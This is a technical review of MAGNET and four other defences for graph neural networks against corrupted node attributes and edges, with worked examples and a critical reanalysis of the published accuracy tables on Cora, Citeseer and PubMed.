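The graph estimate replaces the observed value of a flagged entry. A trusted entry becomes a weighted average of its observed value and the graph estimate. The two count equally when γ = 1, and the observed value has 91% of the weight when γ = 0.1.

The printed formula omits the degree weights. Minimising the objective with them gives

U = (dᵢ M ⊙ X − WᵀṼ) / (dᵢ M + γ),

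where dᵢ applies to the whole of row i. The corresponding update in DoT keeps the degrees, so the omission is not a convention of this type of method. A flagged entry follows the same rule in both versions, because dᵢ multiplies M and M is 0. For trusted entries the difference can be large. With γ = 1, the weight on the observed value is as follows.

| Neighbours | Printed formula | With degree weights |
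|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 80% |
| 37 | 50% | 97% |

Without the degrees, the update would blur trusted entries at well-connected nodes much more than minimising the objective would, and the blurred values would then affect the repair of their neighbours. The gradient-descent version of the update also omits the degrees. If the thresholds include them, as in DoT, but the update of U does not, the loop no longer minimises the stated objective. The omission may be only a simplification in print, and one would have to check the published program to see which version produced the results.

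For q = 1, the update soft-thresholds the difference R − X and adds X back. The threshold is dᵢ/(2γ) for a trusted entry and 0 for a flagged one, so a flagged entry again takes the value R. A trusted entry keeps its observed value if the graph estimate R is within the threshold of it. Otherwise, it moves toward the estimate until the difference equals the threshold. With degree 1 and γ = 1, an observed 1 stays at 1 if the estimate is 0.6 but falls to 0.7 if the estimate is 0.2. This protects correct entries from small adjustments while allowing a correction when the mask has missed a false value.

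### One false word through the loop

In the two-paper graph, suppose someone has added a word to paper 1 that paper 2 does not contain, and the mask flags only paper 1's entry. The correct repair is (0, 0), which is also the exact solution of the objective because it changes no trusted entry and has no detail. Let γ = 1, ν = 0.2, p = 1 and q = 2, and let the loop start from the observed attributes with a multiplier of zero and no inertia. The first update is as follows.

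| | Paper 1 (flagged) | Paper 2 (trusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed value | 1 | 0 |
| Smooth coefficient | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Detail coefficient | 0.421 | −0.421 |
| Detail coefficient after soft thresholding | 0.221 | −0.221 |
| Graph estimate R | 0.832 | 0.168 |
| New value in U | 0.832 | 0.084 |

The false word's value has fallen by only 17%. The formula for a flagged entry does not contain X, but the loop started from X, so the false 1 still affects the coefficients and, through them, the graph estimate. Its effect takes several updates to fade. Paper 2's correct 0 has risen to 0.084 because the observed value supplies only half of its new value.

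Each of the next three updates lowers the false word's value by the same 0.168. By the fifth update, it has fallen to 0.16, and paper 2's value has temporarily risen to 0.16. Both then approach 0 and are within 0.01 of it after eleven updates.

The speed depends on the threshold. The table shows the value of the false word for three choices of ν, with everything else the same.

| Detail penalty ν | After 1 update | After 4 | After 8 | After 15 |
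|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

With the weakest penalty, more than a third of the false word remains when the loop stops, even though the exact solution is still 0. An inertia weight of 0.25, applied from the second update onwards, would lower the final value from 0.37 to 0.18. Under DoT's formula, a penalty of 0.625 corresponds to ν₀ = 10, the smallest value in MAGNET's search. In simple cases like this one, 15 iterations should be enough if MAGNET uses the same formula and a γ near 1. A larger γ would lower the threshold and slow the repair.

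The same calculation restores a deleted word. If paper 1 has a flagged 0 and paper 2 has a trusted 1, each value during the repair is 1 minus the corresponding value in the example, and the missing word's entry returns to 1.

Mistakes in the mask matter because only the mask distinguishes a false word from a rare one during repair. If the detector misses the false word and marks both entries as trusted, the exact solution with ν = 0.2 leaves the false word at 0.83. If the mask flags a genuine word, the repair deletes it as thoroughly as it would a false one.

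### Neighbours with different numbers of links

The example is simple partly because both papers have the same degree. Under the normalised Laplacian L̃, the smoothest pattern is proportional to the square root of each node's degree, so a column in the three-paper chain has no detail when its values are in the ratio 1 : 1.41 : 1. If a word appears in both outer papers and the mask flags only the middle paper's entry, the exact repair for that entry is 1.41, not 1.

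Such a value is impossible in Cora, where entries are 0 or 1, but the objective does not exclude it. A version of W based on the ordinary Laplacian, D − A, would give 1 because its smoothest pattern is constant. Clipping the repaired values to the permitted range would be another simple remedy. The effect is larger when a node has many more links than its neighbours. Conversely, a flagged paper with few links gets a value that is too low when it is next to a well-connected one.

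### A visual test of the repair

Zhou and colleagues also demonstrated the repair on a photograph, where the result is easier to judge by eye than in a table of words. They divided a 480 × 320 pixel image into 2,400 patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Each patch became a node with 64 attributes and edges to the neighbouring patches. They then added Gaussian noise to nine patches and supplied the correct mask, so the test did not involve the autoencoder.

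MAGNET smoothed mainly the corrupted patches and kept the rest of the picture sharp, while BM3D, a standard image-denoising method, blurred the whole picture. The comparison shows the effect of repairing only flagged entries, but it favours MAGNET because BM3D had no information about which patches were noisy. Missing values are also easier to estimate in a photograph, because neighbouring parts tend to be much more alike than the word lists of two papers. The corruption affected fewer than 0.4% of the nodes, so nearly every noisy patch had clean neighbours.

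### From the repaired matrix to class predictions

After the last iteration, U replaces X as the input to an ordinary two-layer GCN, which passes messages along the original edges.

The code that Zhou and colleagues published runs detection, repair and classification as three separate programs. The repair finishes before the classifier starts training, so the labels can affect U only through the choice of settings such as ν₀. In DoT, by contrast, each iteration acts as a layer inside the network. This resembles what Zhang and Zhao call an unrolled network, in which training on labels adjusts the parameters of the denoising steps.

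Because the repair is separate from the classifier, a user can inspect U, compare it with X entry by entry, and pass it to any classifier that accepts numerical attributes. But the classifier cannot correct the repair. If removing a rare word makes papers on one topic harder to recognise, the repair does not use the resulting training error to restore the word.

Unlike ordinary Cora data, the repaired matrix also contains values between 0 and 1, including small fractions for words that many papers do not contain. A GCN can process these values without modification, but its message passing smooths them again. This further weakens a trusted rare word that the repair has already reduced to 0.83.

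## What standard defences do with a bad attribute

MAGNET rewrites suspicious attribute values before classification. The four methods Zhou and colleagues compare it with (APPNP, GNNGuard, ElasticGNN and AirGNN) leave the attributes unchanged and instead change how the network combines a node with its neighbours. They date from 2018 to 2021, and only AirGNN was designed mainly to handle false attributes.

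The same corrupted paper can serve as an example for all four. As before, every paper has four neighbours, and genuine words give a paper's true class a lead of 1 over a rival class. The corrupted paper's false words change its lead to −3. A plain two-layer GCN raises that lead to 0.20, just enough to classify the paper correctly, but lowers each neighbour's lead from 1 to 0.68.

### APPNP: a fixed return to the input

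Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) designed APPNP in *Predict then Propagate* to let distant nodes contribute to a prediction without making the predictions for all nodes too similar. They did not aim to make it resistant to corruption. The network predicts class scores from each node's own attributes, and every round of message passing then mixes a fixed share α of those original scores, X_in, back in. The rule comes from personalised PageRank, which describes a random walk that returns to its starting node with probability α at each step. With α = 0.1, the walk takes nine steps on average before it returns.

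For the corrupted paper, X_in is a prediction based on false words, and about 16% of it remains in the final score. The paper's lead is 0.36 and its neighbours' lead is 0.83, both slightly better than with the GCN. With α = 0.2, however, the false prediction supplies 29% of the score and the paper's lead falls to −0.14, so the classifier gets it wrong. Someone who tunes α on clean data has no reason to avoid that value.

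The weights in APPNP depend only on the graph, and no step compares a paper's words with those of its neighbours. Klicpera and colleagues point out that any two nodes influence each other equally, so the corrupted paper affects a neighbour as much as the neighbour affects it.

Propagation also lets poisoned attributes affect training from farther away. In a two-layer GCN, false words can distort training only if they are within two steps of a labelled paper, but ten rounds of propagation extend that range to ten steps, although the more distant contributions are small.

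### GNNGuard: less weight on edges between dissimilar nodes

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, designed a defence against false edges. The most damaging edge attacks usually connect nodes with different attributes and labels, so GNNGuard measures the cosine similarity s_uv of every pair of linked nodes and uses it to set the weights for message passing:

- weight on neighbour v: (s_uv / Σ_w s_uw) × N/(N + 1)
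- weight on node u itself: 1/(N + 1)

The sum runs over u's neighbours, and N is the number of neighbours with nonzero similarity to u. A learned test then removes edges whose weights look suspicious. Each layer repeats the calculation using the current representations instead of the original attributes, and keeps part of the previous layer's weights so that the graph does not change too abruptly during training.

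GNNGuard works well when the attributes are correct. On Cora, false edges chosen by Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy on the targeted papers to 25.0%, and GNNGuard raised it to 70.5%. When Metattack altered 25% of the edges, GNNGuard raised overall accuracy from 53.1% to 72.9%. In both tests, GNNGuard used true attributes as evidence against false edges. When a node's attribute row is false, GNNGuard may weaken genuine edges.

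Suppose the corrupted paper shares no words with its four neighbours. Then N is 0 and the paper's weight on itself is 1, so its lead stays at −3. Each neighbour gives the corrupted paper no weight and divides its weight equally among itself and its three other neighbours, so its lead stays at 1. GNNGuard protects the neighbours completely, but it also stops the corrupted paper from receiving their information, which is the only help available to it.

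A few shared words can change this. If the corrupted paper shares exactly one word with each neighbour, all four similarities are equally low. The formula divides each similarity by their sum, so each neighbour gets a weight of 0.2, the same as in a GCN. In the other direction, if genuine linked papers share four of their 18 words, a neighbour gives the corrupted paper a weight of only 0.06. That would be close to ideal, provided the learned test does not remove the edge.

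Isolation is a likely reason GNNGuard did worse than the undefended GCN on Cora after attribute injection, but this is hard to confirm because a single accuracy figure covers both corrupted and clean papers. Zhou and colleagues also passed the output of GNNGuard's layers to a separate two-layer GCN, which would have partly reconnected the corrupted papers if it used the original edges.

Zhang and Zitnik also describe a version for heterophilic graphs that compares the pattern of links around two nodes instead of their attributes. False words in the attributes could not affect which edges this version treats as reliable, but it would not detect them either. Its tests used synthetic graphs whose nodes had no attributes.

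### ElasticGNN: two kinds of smoothing across edges

Xiaorui Liu led the work on both ElasticGNN and AirGNN. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Elastic Graph Neural Networks*, kept APPNP's order of prediction first and propagation second, but changed what the propagation minimises. For final scores F, the objective is

λ₁ Σ ‖F_u/√d̃_u − F_v/√d̃_v‖ + (λ₂/2) Σ ‖F_u/√d̃_u − F_v/√d̃_v‖² + ½ ‖F − X_in‖²,

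where both sums run over all edges. The λ₂ term is the usual squared smoothing, which penalises a difference of 4 sixteen times as much as a difference of 1. The λ₁ term penalises it only four times as much, so it removes small differences and tolerates large ones. The last term keeps every entry of F close to the original prediction.

Each round performs one APPNP step with α = 1/(1 + λ₂), then a correction that limits the strength of each edge's pull to λ₁. Setting λ₁ to 0 gives APPNP exactly.

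The limit on the pull determines what happens to the corrupted paper. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 3, a setting that Liu, Jin and colleagues used in some of their tests, the λ₁ term can pull the paper's lead upwards by at most 3/√5 = 1.34 per edge, or 5.37 over four edges. This is more than the gap of 4 between the corrupted paper and its neighbours, so the pull can close it. If the process runs to convergence, the paper's lead returns to 1 and its neighbours' leads stay at 1, because the error spreads thinly over the whole graph.

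If the false words are more misleading and give the paper a lead of −9, the gap is 10 and the λ₁ term cannot close it. The squared smoothing helps, but the term that keeps F close to X_in counteracts larger corrections more strongly, and the final lead is −0.36. Zhou and colleagues criticise ElasticGNN for keeping F close to the input even where the input is corrupt.

Tolerating large differences helps against false edges, which link papers that should differ. Liu, Jin and colleagues divided the average difference across edges that join papers with different labels by the average across edges that join papers with the same label. On Cora, the ratio was 2.03 for ElasticGNN and 1.57 for APPNP. ElasticGNN gave nearly equal scores to the two ends of 37% of edges, compared with 2% for APPNP.

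"Elastic Graph Neural Networks" tested robustness only against edge attacks. When Metattack changed 15% of Cora's edges, a GCN reached 65.1% accuracy, ElasticGNN with squared smoothing alone reached 72.2%, and the full method reached 77.2%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from squared smoothing, which APPNP also uses. On Citeseer, the full method's advantage over squared smoothing disappeared when the attack changed 20% of the edges.

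### AirGNN: a separate residual weight for each node

AirGNN reverses the two penalties. Liu and colleagues kept the squared penalty for differences across edges and made the penalty for leaving the input grow only in proportion to the distance:

λ Σ ‖X_i − X_in,i‖ + (1 − λ) tr(Xᵀ(I − Â)X).

The first sum runs over nodes, and λ is between 0 and 1. ElasticGNN tolerates a few large differences between neighbours, whereas AirGNN tolerates them between a node's input and its output. AirGNN therefore allows the large correction at a single node that a false attribute row requires.

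Each round has three steps:

1. Average over neighbours. With the step size γ = 1/(2(1 − λ)) that Liu and colleagues used, this is simply Y = ÂX_k.
2. Compute an adaptive score for each node: β_i = max(1 − γλ/‖Y_i − X_in,i‖, 0).
3. Combine the average with the input: X_(k+1),i = (1 − β_i)X_in,i + β_iY_i.

The norm in the second step measures how far a node's input is from its neighbourhood average. Suppose λ = 0.5, which gives γλ = 0.5. A node at a distance of 2 has β = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, so three quarters of its new value comes from the neighbourhood and one quarter from its own input. A node at a distance of 0.5 has β = 0 and keeps its input unchanged.

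Under this rule, a node moves towards its neighbourhood average and stops when it is γλ away. The node in the example starts 2 away and ends 0.5 away. If it had started 20 away, it would also end 0.5 away, with β = 0.975. In APPNP, by contrast, the remaining distance grows in proportion to the error.

For the corrupted paper with a lead of −3, the first round gives a neighbourhood average of 0.2 and a new lead of −0.3. The neighbours' leads fall to 0.7, then return to 1 over the next few rounds, and the corrupted paper's lead settles at 0.375. A starting lead of −9 settles at the same value.

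β is a single number for the whole node, and the neural network has already turned the node's words into scores by the time AirGNN computes it. If one word in a paper is false and the other 17 are genuine, AirGNN cannot discount the false one alone. It also relies on the neighbours being right. If they share the same false attributes, the distance is small and the false input survives.

### AirGNN's tests with Gaussian noise and Nettack

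Liu and colleagues trained on clean data and then corrupted test nodes. The *Appendix for Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual* gives exact figures for Gaussian replacement on Cora, including figures for APPNP without its residual connection.

| Accuracy on Cora | APPNP | APPNP without residual | AirGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% noisy: noisy nodes | 17.0% | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| 10% noisy: normal nodes | 71.2% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
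| 10% noisy: all nodes | 65.7% | 68.2% | 71.0% |
| 30% noisy: noisy nodes | 17.8% | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| 30% noisy: normal nodes | 53.0% | 49.7% | 52.7% |
| 30% noisy: all nodes | 42.5% | 45.5% | 47.0% |

APPNP classified noisy papers only slightly better than guessing among seven classes, which would give about 14%. AirGNN did much better, but so did APPNP without the residual, and the small differences between those two on noisy papers are well within the variation between runs. Unlike that version of APPNP, AirGNN keeps the residual for normal papers. This raised accuracy on normal papers by about three points at 10% noise, and brought it level with ordinary APPNP at 30%.

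AirGNN's protection barely reduces accuracy when the data are clean. It scored 83.9% on clean Cora, compared with 84.2% for APPNP. When some papers were noisy, though, AirGNN still misclassified more than half of them, and its accuracy on the normal papers was about ten points lower than on clean data.

AirGNN's accuracy dropped quickly at high noise levels on several larger graphs. Liu and colleagues attribute this to λ, which they had tuned on clean data. Retuning λ on corrupted validation nodes greatly improved accuracy on Coauthor-CS. A user could do this without knowing which nodes are corrupted, but would need labelled nodes that are about as corrupted as the rest.

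In the Nettack tests, AirGNN was the most accurate method on the attacked papers, and its advantage grew with the number of attributes changed. An ordinary neural network, which does not use edges, lost the most accuracy. This supports the view that neighbours help a corrupted node more than they harm it when only 40 nodes are attacked.

The average adaptive scores show how well the rule distinguished the two groups:

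| Average β | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: abnormal nodes | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.996 |
| Gaussian noise: normal nodes | 0.924 | 0.807 | 0.869 |
| Nettack: abnormal nodes | 0.987 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Nettack: normal nodes | 0.922 | 0.689 | 0.826 |

On Cora, the residual weight, 1 − β, is easier to interpret than the two averages, which look close. Under Gaussian noise it was 0.076 for normal nodes, not far from APPNP's α of 0.1 in the example, and 0.002 for abnormal nodes, 38 times smaller. Under Nettack the weights were 0.078 and 0.013, only a sixfold difference. Changed words that stay within the normal range are harder to identify than random numbers, even with 80 changes per paper.

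Liu and colleagues suggest using β to detect anomalies, but averages alone do not show how reliable that would be. Normal papers on Cora have an average score of 0.924, so most already score high, and many could score as high as corrupted ones. A user would need to know how much the two distributions overlap before choosing a cut-off.

### Edges, whole nodes or single entries

The next table shows the results of the worked example and adds the more extreme case for every method. A positive lead means a correct classification. The figures for APPNP, ElasticGNN and AirGNN are the values these methods approach after many rounds.

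| | False paper, from −3 | Its neighbours | False paper, from −9 | Its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, two layers | 0.20 | 0.68 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| APPNP, α = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.83 | −0.59 | 0.58 |
| GNNGuard, no shared words | −3 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| ElasticGNN, λ₁ = λ₂ = 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.36 | 1.00 |
| AirGNN, λ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Other settings would change the numbers, and real papers differ from their neighbours even when every word is correct. The same calculation applies to a genuine paper on the rival topic whose four neighbours all belong to the first topic. A positive lead would misclassify that paper. If it starts at −3, ElasticGNN and AirGNN would both make this mistake, whereas GNNGuard would classify it correctly. None of the methods has information that distinguishes an unusual paper from a corrupted one.

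They also differ in what they can adjust:

| | What it adjusts | Basis for the adjustment | Changes the stored attributes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | Nothing; the same residual weight everywhere | None | No |
| GNNGuard | Edges | Similarity of the two nodes | No |
| ElasticGNN | Smoothing across each edge | Difference between the two nodes' scores | No |
| AirGNN | Whole nodes | Distance from the neighbourhood average | No |
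| MAGNET | Single entries | Reconstruction error | Yes, X becomes U |

The first four methods therefore produce no corrected record, but they cannot permanently delete a genuine rare word. A poor setting for λ or α affects one set of predictions and leaves the original data intact.

The way Zhou and colleagues built APPNP and ElasticGNN complicates the comparison with MAGNET. They used three blocks, each with a fully connected layer and a graph convolution, whereas the original designs finish all the learned transformations before propagation starts. If the blocks replaced that arrangement, the two baselines may have behaved differently from the methods described here.

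### What later comparisons found

Most later tests of these defences concern false edges, so they provide only indirect evidence about false attributes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) designed attacks tailored to each of seven defences. All seven were less robust than their original papers had reported, and an undefended GCN did better than some of them. SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. An attacker who edits attributes could similarly exploit a defence's known rule. Against AirGNN, for instance, they could choose false words that keep a paper's predicted scores close to its neighbourhood average.

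*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* includes GNNGuard, ElasticGNN and a newer method, RUNG, which aims to correct a bias in the kind of smoothing ElasticGNN uses. The λ₁ term limits the pull across a large difference but never removes it, so several false edges can still pull a node in the wrong direction. Reducing that pull should help against false edges but could be counterproductive against false attributes, because the pull from genuine neighbours corrects the false paper in the worked example.

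Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight models, including APPNP and AirGNN, under edge attacks. AirGNN was the most accurate on Cora and Citeseer at every strength of Metattack. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, its accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 66.0% for APPNP and 64.6% for a GCN. On PubMed, however, Nettack reduced AirGNN's accuracy to 30.0% with only two changed edges per target, while APPNP's stayed at 77.8%.

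AirGNN's rule may help explain that collapse. The distance is large whether the node's own row is false or its neighbours are, and in both cases β rises and the node's own input loses its influence. When the edges are false, this discards the correct information and keeps the false. This cannot be the whole explanation, because AirGNN did better than APPNP on Citeseer under the same attack (77.9% against 66.4%).

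Direct tests on attributes are less common. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that few methods defend against changes to attributes, and compares a newer defence, GCORN, with baselines that include AirGNN. Abbahaddou presents the same comparison. The attacks include Gaussian noise of adjustable strength and a gradient-based attack with full access to the model. Both change normalised attributes that can take any value, so they resemble small changes to PubMed's word weights more closely than copying a row of zeros and ones in Cora.

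## Accuracy after repair compared with standard defences

Zhou and colleagues compared MAGNET with the other four defences by corrupting a graph's node attributes, running each method on the corrupted graph and measuring the share of test nodes it classified correctly. MAGNET had the highest accuracy in nearly every test, but ElasticGNN and AirGNN came closer to it than the paper's summary suggests. MAGNET's best-known result, on Cora, also conflicts with another table in the same paper.

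### How the comparison worked

The experiments used the public splits of the citation networks, and each accuracy is an average over ten repetitions. Because every method received the same corrupted attributes, the standard deviations mainly reflect differences between training runs. They don't measure how much the results would change if other papers had false words. Liu and colleagues did measure this for AirGNN, by drawing the noisy nodes ten times.

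The experiments tested three versions of MAGNET. The first had no mask, so it treated every entry as reliable and could only smooth the whole matrix. The second used the autoencoder's estimated mask, as a real user would, and the third used the true mask, which is known only in experiments. All three used the same type of classifier as the undefended baseline, so the gain over that baseline comes from the change in the attributes.

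All methods shared the same 36 combinations of settings: three learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.005, three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 64 or 128 hidden units, and 200 or 500 training epochs. MAGNET also had three values of ν₀ and four pairs of p and q, bringing its total to 432.

The published ranges omit the parameters that control how strongly the other defences act: α in APPNP, λ₁ and λ₂ in ElasticGNN, and λ in AirGNN. If these stayed at values meant for clean data, the comparison favours MAGNET.

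### Results on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed

The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| | Cora, injection | Citeseer, injection | PubMed, injection | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Metattack | PubMed, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean attributes | 81.26 | 71.77 | 79.01 | 81.26 | 71.77 | 79.01 |
| GCN, corrupted attributes | 69.06 | 57.58 | 67.69 | 75.07 | 55.32 | 72.88 |
| APPNP | 68.46 | 60.04 | 68.70 | 73.49 | 55.67 | 70.63 |
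| GNNGuard | 61.96 | 55.0 | 66.88 | 72.02 | 57.64 | 71.10 |
| ElasticGNN | 77.74 | 64.61 | 71.23 | 79.25 | 67.29 | 71.95 |
| AirGNN | 76.22 | 62.14 | 74.73 | 78.94 | 65.58 | 78.58 |
| MAGNET, no mask | 75.88 | 59.22 | 68.97 | 77.11 | 62.49 | 75.83 |
| MAGNET, estimated mask | 79.07 | 64.79 | 75.41 | 79.04 | 67.40 | 78.63 |
| MAGNET, true mask | 78.48 | 68.55 | 75.63 | 80.88 | 67.46 | 79.16 |

With the estimated mask, MAGNET beat the undefended GCN by 4 to 12 points in all six tests. It also beat every other defence in five of them, but its lead was less than 0.2 points in three of those.

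ACGMAE is missing from the table because Shen and colleagues tested it on a different kind of corruption.

### The recovered share

A gain of five points means more if corruption cost six points than if it cost sixteen. The recovered share takes this into account:

recovered share = (S − S_corrupted) / (S_clean − S_corrupted).

S is the accuracy of the defence, and the other two terms are the accuracies of an undefended GCN with corrupted and with clean attributes. The share is 0% if the defence did no better than the undefended GCN on corrupted data, 100% if it matched the GCN on clean data, and negative if it lowered accuracy. For MAGNET on Cora after injection, the calculation is (79.07 − 69.06) / (81.26 − 69.06) = 10.01 / 12.20, or 82%.

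| Recovered share | Cora, injection | Citeseer, injection | PubMed, injection | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Metattack | PubMed, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | −5% | 17% | 9% | −26% | 2% | −37% |
| GNNGuard | −58% | −18% | −7% | −49% | 14% | −29% |
| ElasticGNN | 71% | 50% | 31% | 68% | 73% | −15% |
| AirGNN | 59% | 32% | 62% | 63% | 62% | 93% |
| MAGNET, no mask | 56% | 12% | 11% | 33% | 44% | 48% |
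| MAGNET, estimated mask | 82% | 51% | 68% | 64% | 73% | 94% |
| MAGNET, true mask | 77% | 77% | 70% | 94% | 74% | 102% |

Zhou and colleagues write that MAGNET recovers "at most 94% test accuracy" on homophilic graphs. That figure is the share of lost accuracy that MAGNET recovered on PubMed under Metattack, not a test accuracy, and AirGNN recovered 93% in the same test. Metattack lowered the GCN's accuracy on PubMed by only 6.13 points, of which MAGNET restored 5.75. After an injection attack on PubMed, MAGNET restored 7.72 points, but this was only 68% of a larger loss.

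The recovered share can also overstate how much a method repairs, because it compares every method with a GCN. Some methods may classify clean data better than a GCN, so part of their share could be an advantage they had before any corruption. The paper reports clean accuracy only for the GCN, so readers cannot subtract this advantage. On PubMed, for example, the true-mask share is 102%. A repair cannot restore more than the corruption took away, so either the smoothing itself helped the classifier a little or the extra 0.15 points are chance.

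The missing clean results also matter to users who suspect corruption but are not sure of it. They would want to know what MAGNET does to attributes that are all correct, since its mask would still flag genuine rare words.

### Whether the other defences failed

Zhou and colleagues write that the four baselines "fail to recover a robust embedding" from the corrupted data. This fairly describes GNNGuard, which did worse than no defence in five of the six tests, and APPNP, which did worse in three and never recovered more than 17%.

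ElasticGNN and AirGNN came close to MAGNET's accuracy in four tests. ElasticGNN was 0.18 points behind MAGNET on Citeseer after injection and 0.11 behind under Metattack. It was ahead on Cora under Metattack, with 79.25% against MAGNET's 79.04%. AirGNN was 0.05 points behind MAGNET on PubMed under Metattack. MAGNET's standard deviation in these four tests was between 0.3 and 0.8 points, so the order of the methods could easily change in a second set of ten runs.

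MAGNET's advantage is mainly its consistency. ElasticGNN nearly matched it on Citeseer but fell below the undefended GCN on PubMed under Metattack. AirGNN improved on the GCN in all six tests but trailed MAGNET by 2.65 points on Citeseer after injection. The recovered share averaged 72% for MAGNET, 62% for AirGNN and 46% for ElasticGNN across the six tests.

MAGNET led by more than 0.2 points in only two tests, both using injection. It beat AirGNN by 0.68 points on PubMed and ElasticGNN by 1.33 points on Cora, though the Cora result is in doubt.

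### Two results for Cora

Besides the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues published an ablation, tests that vary one part of a method at a time. It lists MAGNET's accuracy for each mask with p = 0 or 1 and q = 1 or 2. For Cora after injection, the best of the four results with the estimated mask is 76.81%, lower than the 79.07% in the main table.

The ablation covers three masks in eight tests, or 24 combinations. In 23 of them, the accuracy in the main table equals the highest of the four accuracies in the ablation. The exception is the estimated mask on Cora after injection.

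Random variation is unlikely to explain the 2.26-point difference between the two averages. The standard deviations are 0.56 and 0.98 points over ten runs each, so two averages of the same experiment should rarely differ by more than about 0.7 points.

The choice between the two figures changes the ranking on Cora:

| Cora, injection | With 79.07% | With 76.81% |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered share | 82% | 64% |
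| Compared with ElasticGNN (77.74%) | 1.33 points ahead | 0.93 points behind |
| Compared with AirGNN (76.22%) | 2.85 points ahead | 0.59 points ahead |
| Compared with the true mask (78.48%) | 0.59 points ahead | 1.67 points behind |

The last row is a reason to prefer the lower figure. Zhou and colleagues present the true mask as the upper limit on MAGNET's performance, and an estimated mask that misses about 40% of the false entries should not beat it. This argument is not decisive, because in the ablation with p = 1 and q = 2, the estimated mask beat the true one on Cora under Metattack, 79.04% to 77.16%. An estimated mask also flags some correct entries, and smoothing those may help the classifier.

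The 79.07% in the main table could be a misprint, but the same figure appears in the table of running times, and the appendix calculates the 82% from it. It could also be a genuine result from a later run with better settings, after which the ablation was not updated. The objective allows values of p between 0 and 1, which the ablation does not cover. Smaller inconsistencies show that the tables contain some errors. For MAGNET on Citeseer after injection, both tables give 64.79%, but one gives a standard deviation of 0.73 and the other 0.14. The appendix lists a recovered share of 72% for the true mask on Citeseer, but calculating it from the accuracies gives 77%.

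Zhou and colleagues report both Cora figures in their 2023 conference paper but do not explain the difference. The instructions supplied with their code give neither the expected accuracies nor the settings used to obtain them. Until someone reproduces the higher figure, it is safer to say that MAGNET and ElasticGNN performed about equally well on Cora.

The lower figure would also weaken the indirect evidence that the mask has few false alarms, because that evidence relied on the estimated and true masks leading to nearly the same accuracy on Cora. It would have little effect on the overall comparison, since MAGNET's average recovered share over the six tests would drop only from 72% to 69%.

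### The gain from masking and the gain from smoothing

Trusted entries hardly change when q = 1, so the ablation can separate the effect of replacing flagged entries from the effect of smoothing trusted ones.

The q = 1 update leaves a trusted entry unchanged if the graph estimate is within dᵢ/(2γ) of it. With γ = 1, this distance is at least 1 for any paper with two or more neighbours, so an observed 0 or 1 stays as it is for any estimate between 0 and 1. Without a mask, every entry is trusted and the repair should do nothing. As expected, accuracy with p = 1, q = 1 and no mask matched the undefended GCN's to two decimal places in five of the six citation tests, and differed by 0.06 points in the other.

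Using a mask with q = 1 shows the effect of masking alone, and using q = 2 without a mask shows the effect of smoothing alone. In the table, p is always 1.

| | Neither (GCN) | Smoothing only | Masking only, estimated mask | Both, estimated mask | Masking only, true mask | Both, true mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, injection | 69.06 | 75.88 | 72.76 | 76.81 | 78.48 | 77.57 |
| Citeseer, injection | 57.58 | 59.22 | 63.60 | 64.79 | 68.55 | 64.29 |
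| PubMed, injection | 67.69 | 68.97 | 75.41 | 71.13 | 75.63 | 75.19 |
| Cora, Metattack | 75.07 | 77.11 | 78.18 | 79.04 | 79.99 | 77.16 |
| Citeseer, Metattack | 55.32 | 62.49 | 63.22 | 67.40 | 65.50 | 67.33 |
| PubMed, Metattack | 72.88 | 75.83 | 78.63 | 74.47 | 79.14 | 75.04 |

On Cora after injection, most of the gain came from smoothing, which raised accuracy by 6.82 points without any detector. Adding the estimated mask raised it by only another 0.93 points, or 3.19 if the disputed 79.07% is used. Masking helped more on Citeseer and PubMed after injection, where masking alone gained 6.02 and 7.72 points respectively, while smoothing alone gained less than two. Masking alone was also better than smoothing alone in all three Metattack tests, although only narrowly on Citeseer.

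Comparing the two masks at q = 1 shows how much a better detector could add. After injection on Cora, masking with the true mask raised accuracy by 9.42 points, while the autoencoder's estimated mask raised it by 3.70, or 39% of the possible gain. The share was 55% on Citeseer and 97% on PubMed. Under Metattack, it was 63% on Cora, 78% on Citeseer and 92% on PubMed.

Cora's 39% is well below the 60% of corrupted entries that its mask finds. Repairing the entries it finds may help less than repairing the ones it misses would. False alarms may also remove genuine words, which would cancel some of the benefit. PubMed's high figure is harder to explain, because small changes to its word weights can easily stay below the threshold τ. Perhaps these changes are too small to affect the classifier.

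Even with a perfect mask, the GCN's accuracy after injection remained below its clean accuracy, by 2.78 points on Cora, 3.22 on Citeseer and 3.38 on PubMed. A paper's neighbours can indicate which words are typical of its subject, but not which particular words the corruption deleted.

### Choosing p and q

Zhou and colleagues recommend p = 1 and q = 2 when the mask may be unreliable. In the ablation, this was the best setting for the estimated mask on Cora, Citeseer and Coauthor-CS, but q = 1 was better on PubMed and Wiki-CS. On PubMed, the recommended setting lowered accuracy by about four points under either corruption. On Wiki-CS, it reduced accuracy to 60.08%, 5.36 points lower than with no defence, while q = 1 gave 72.40%.

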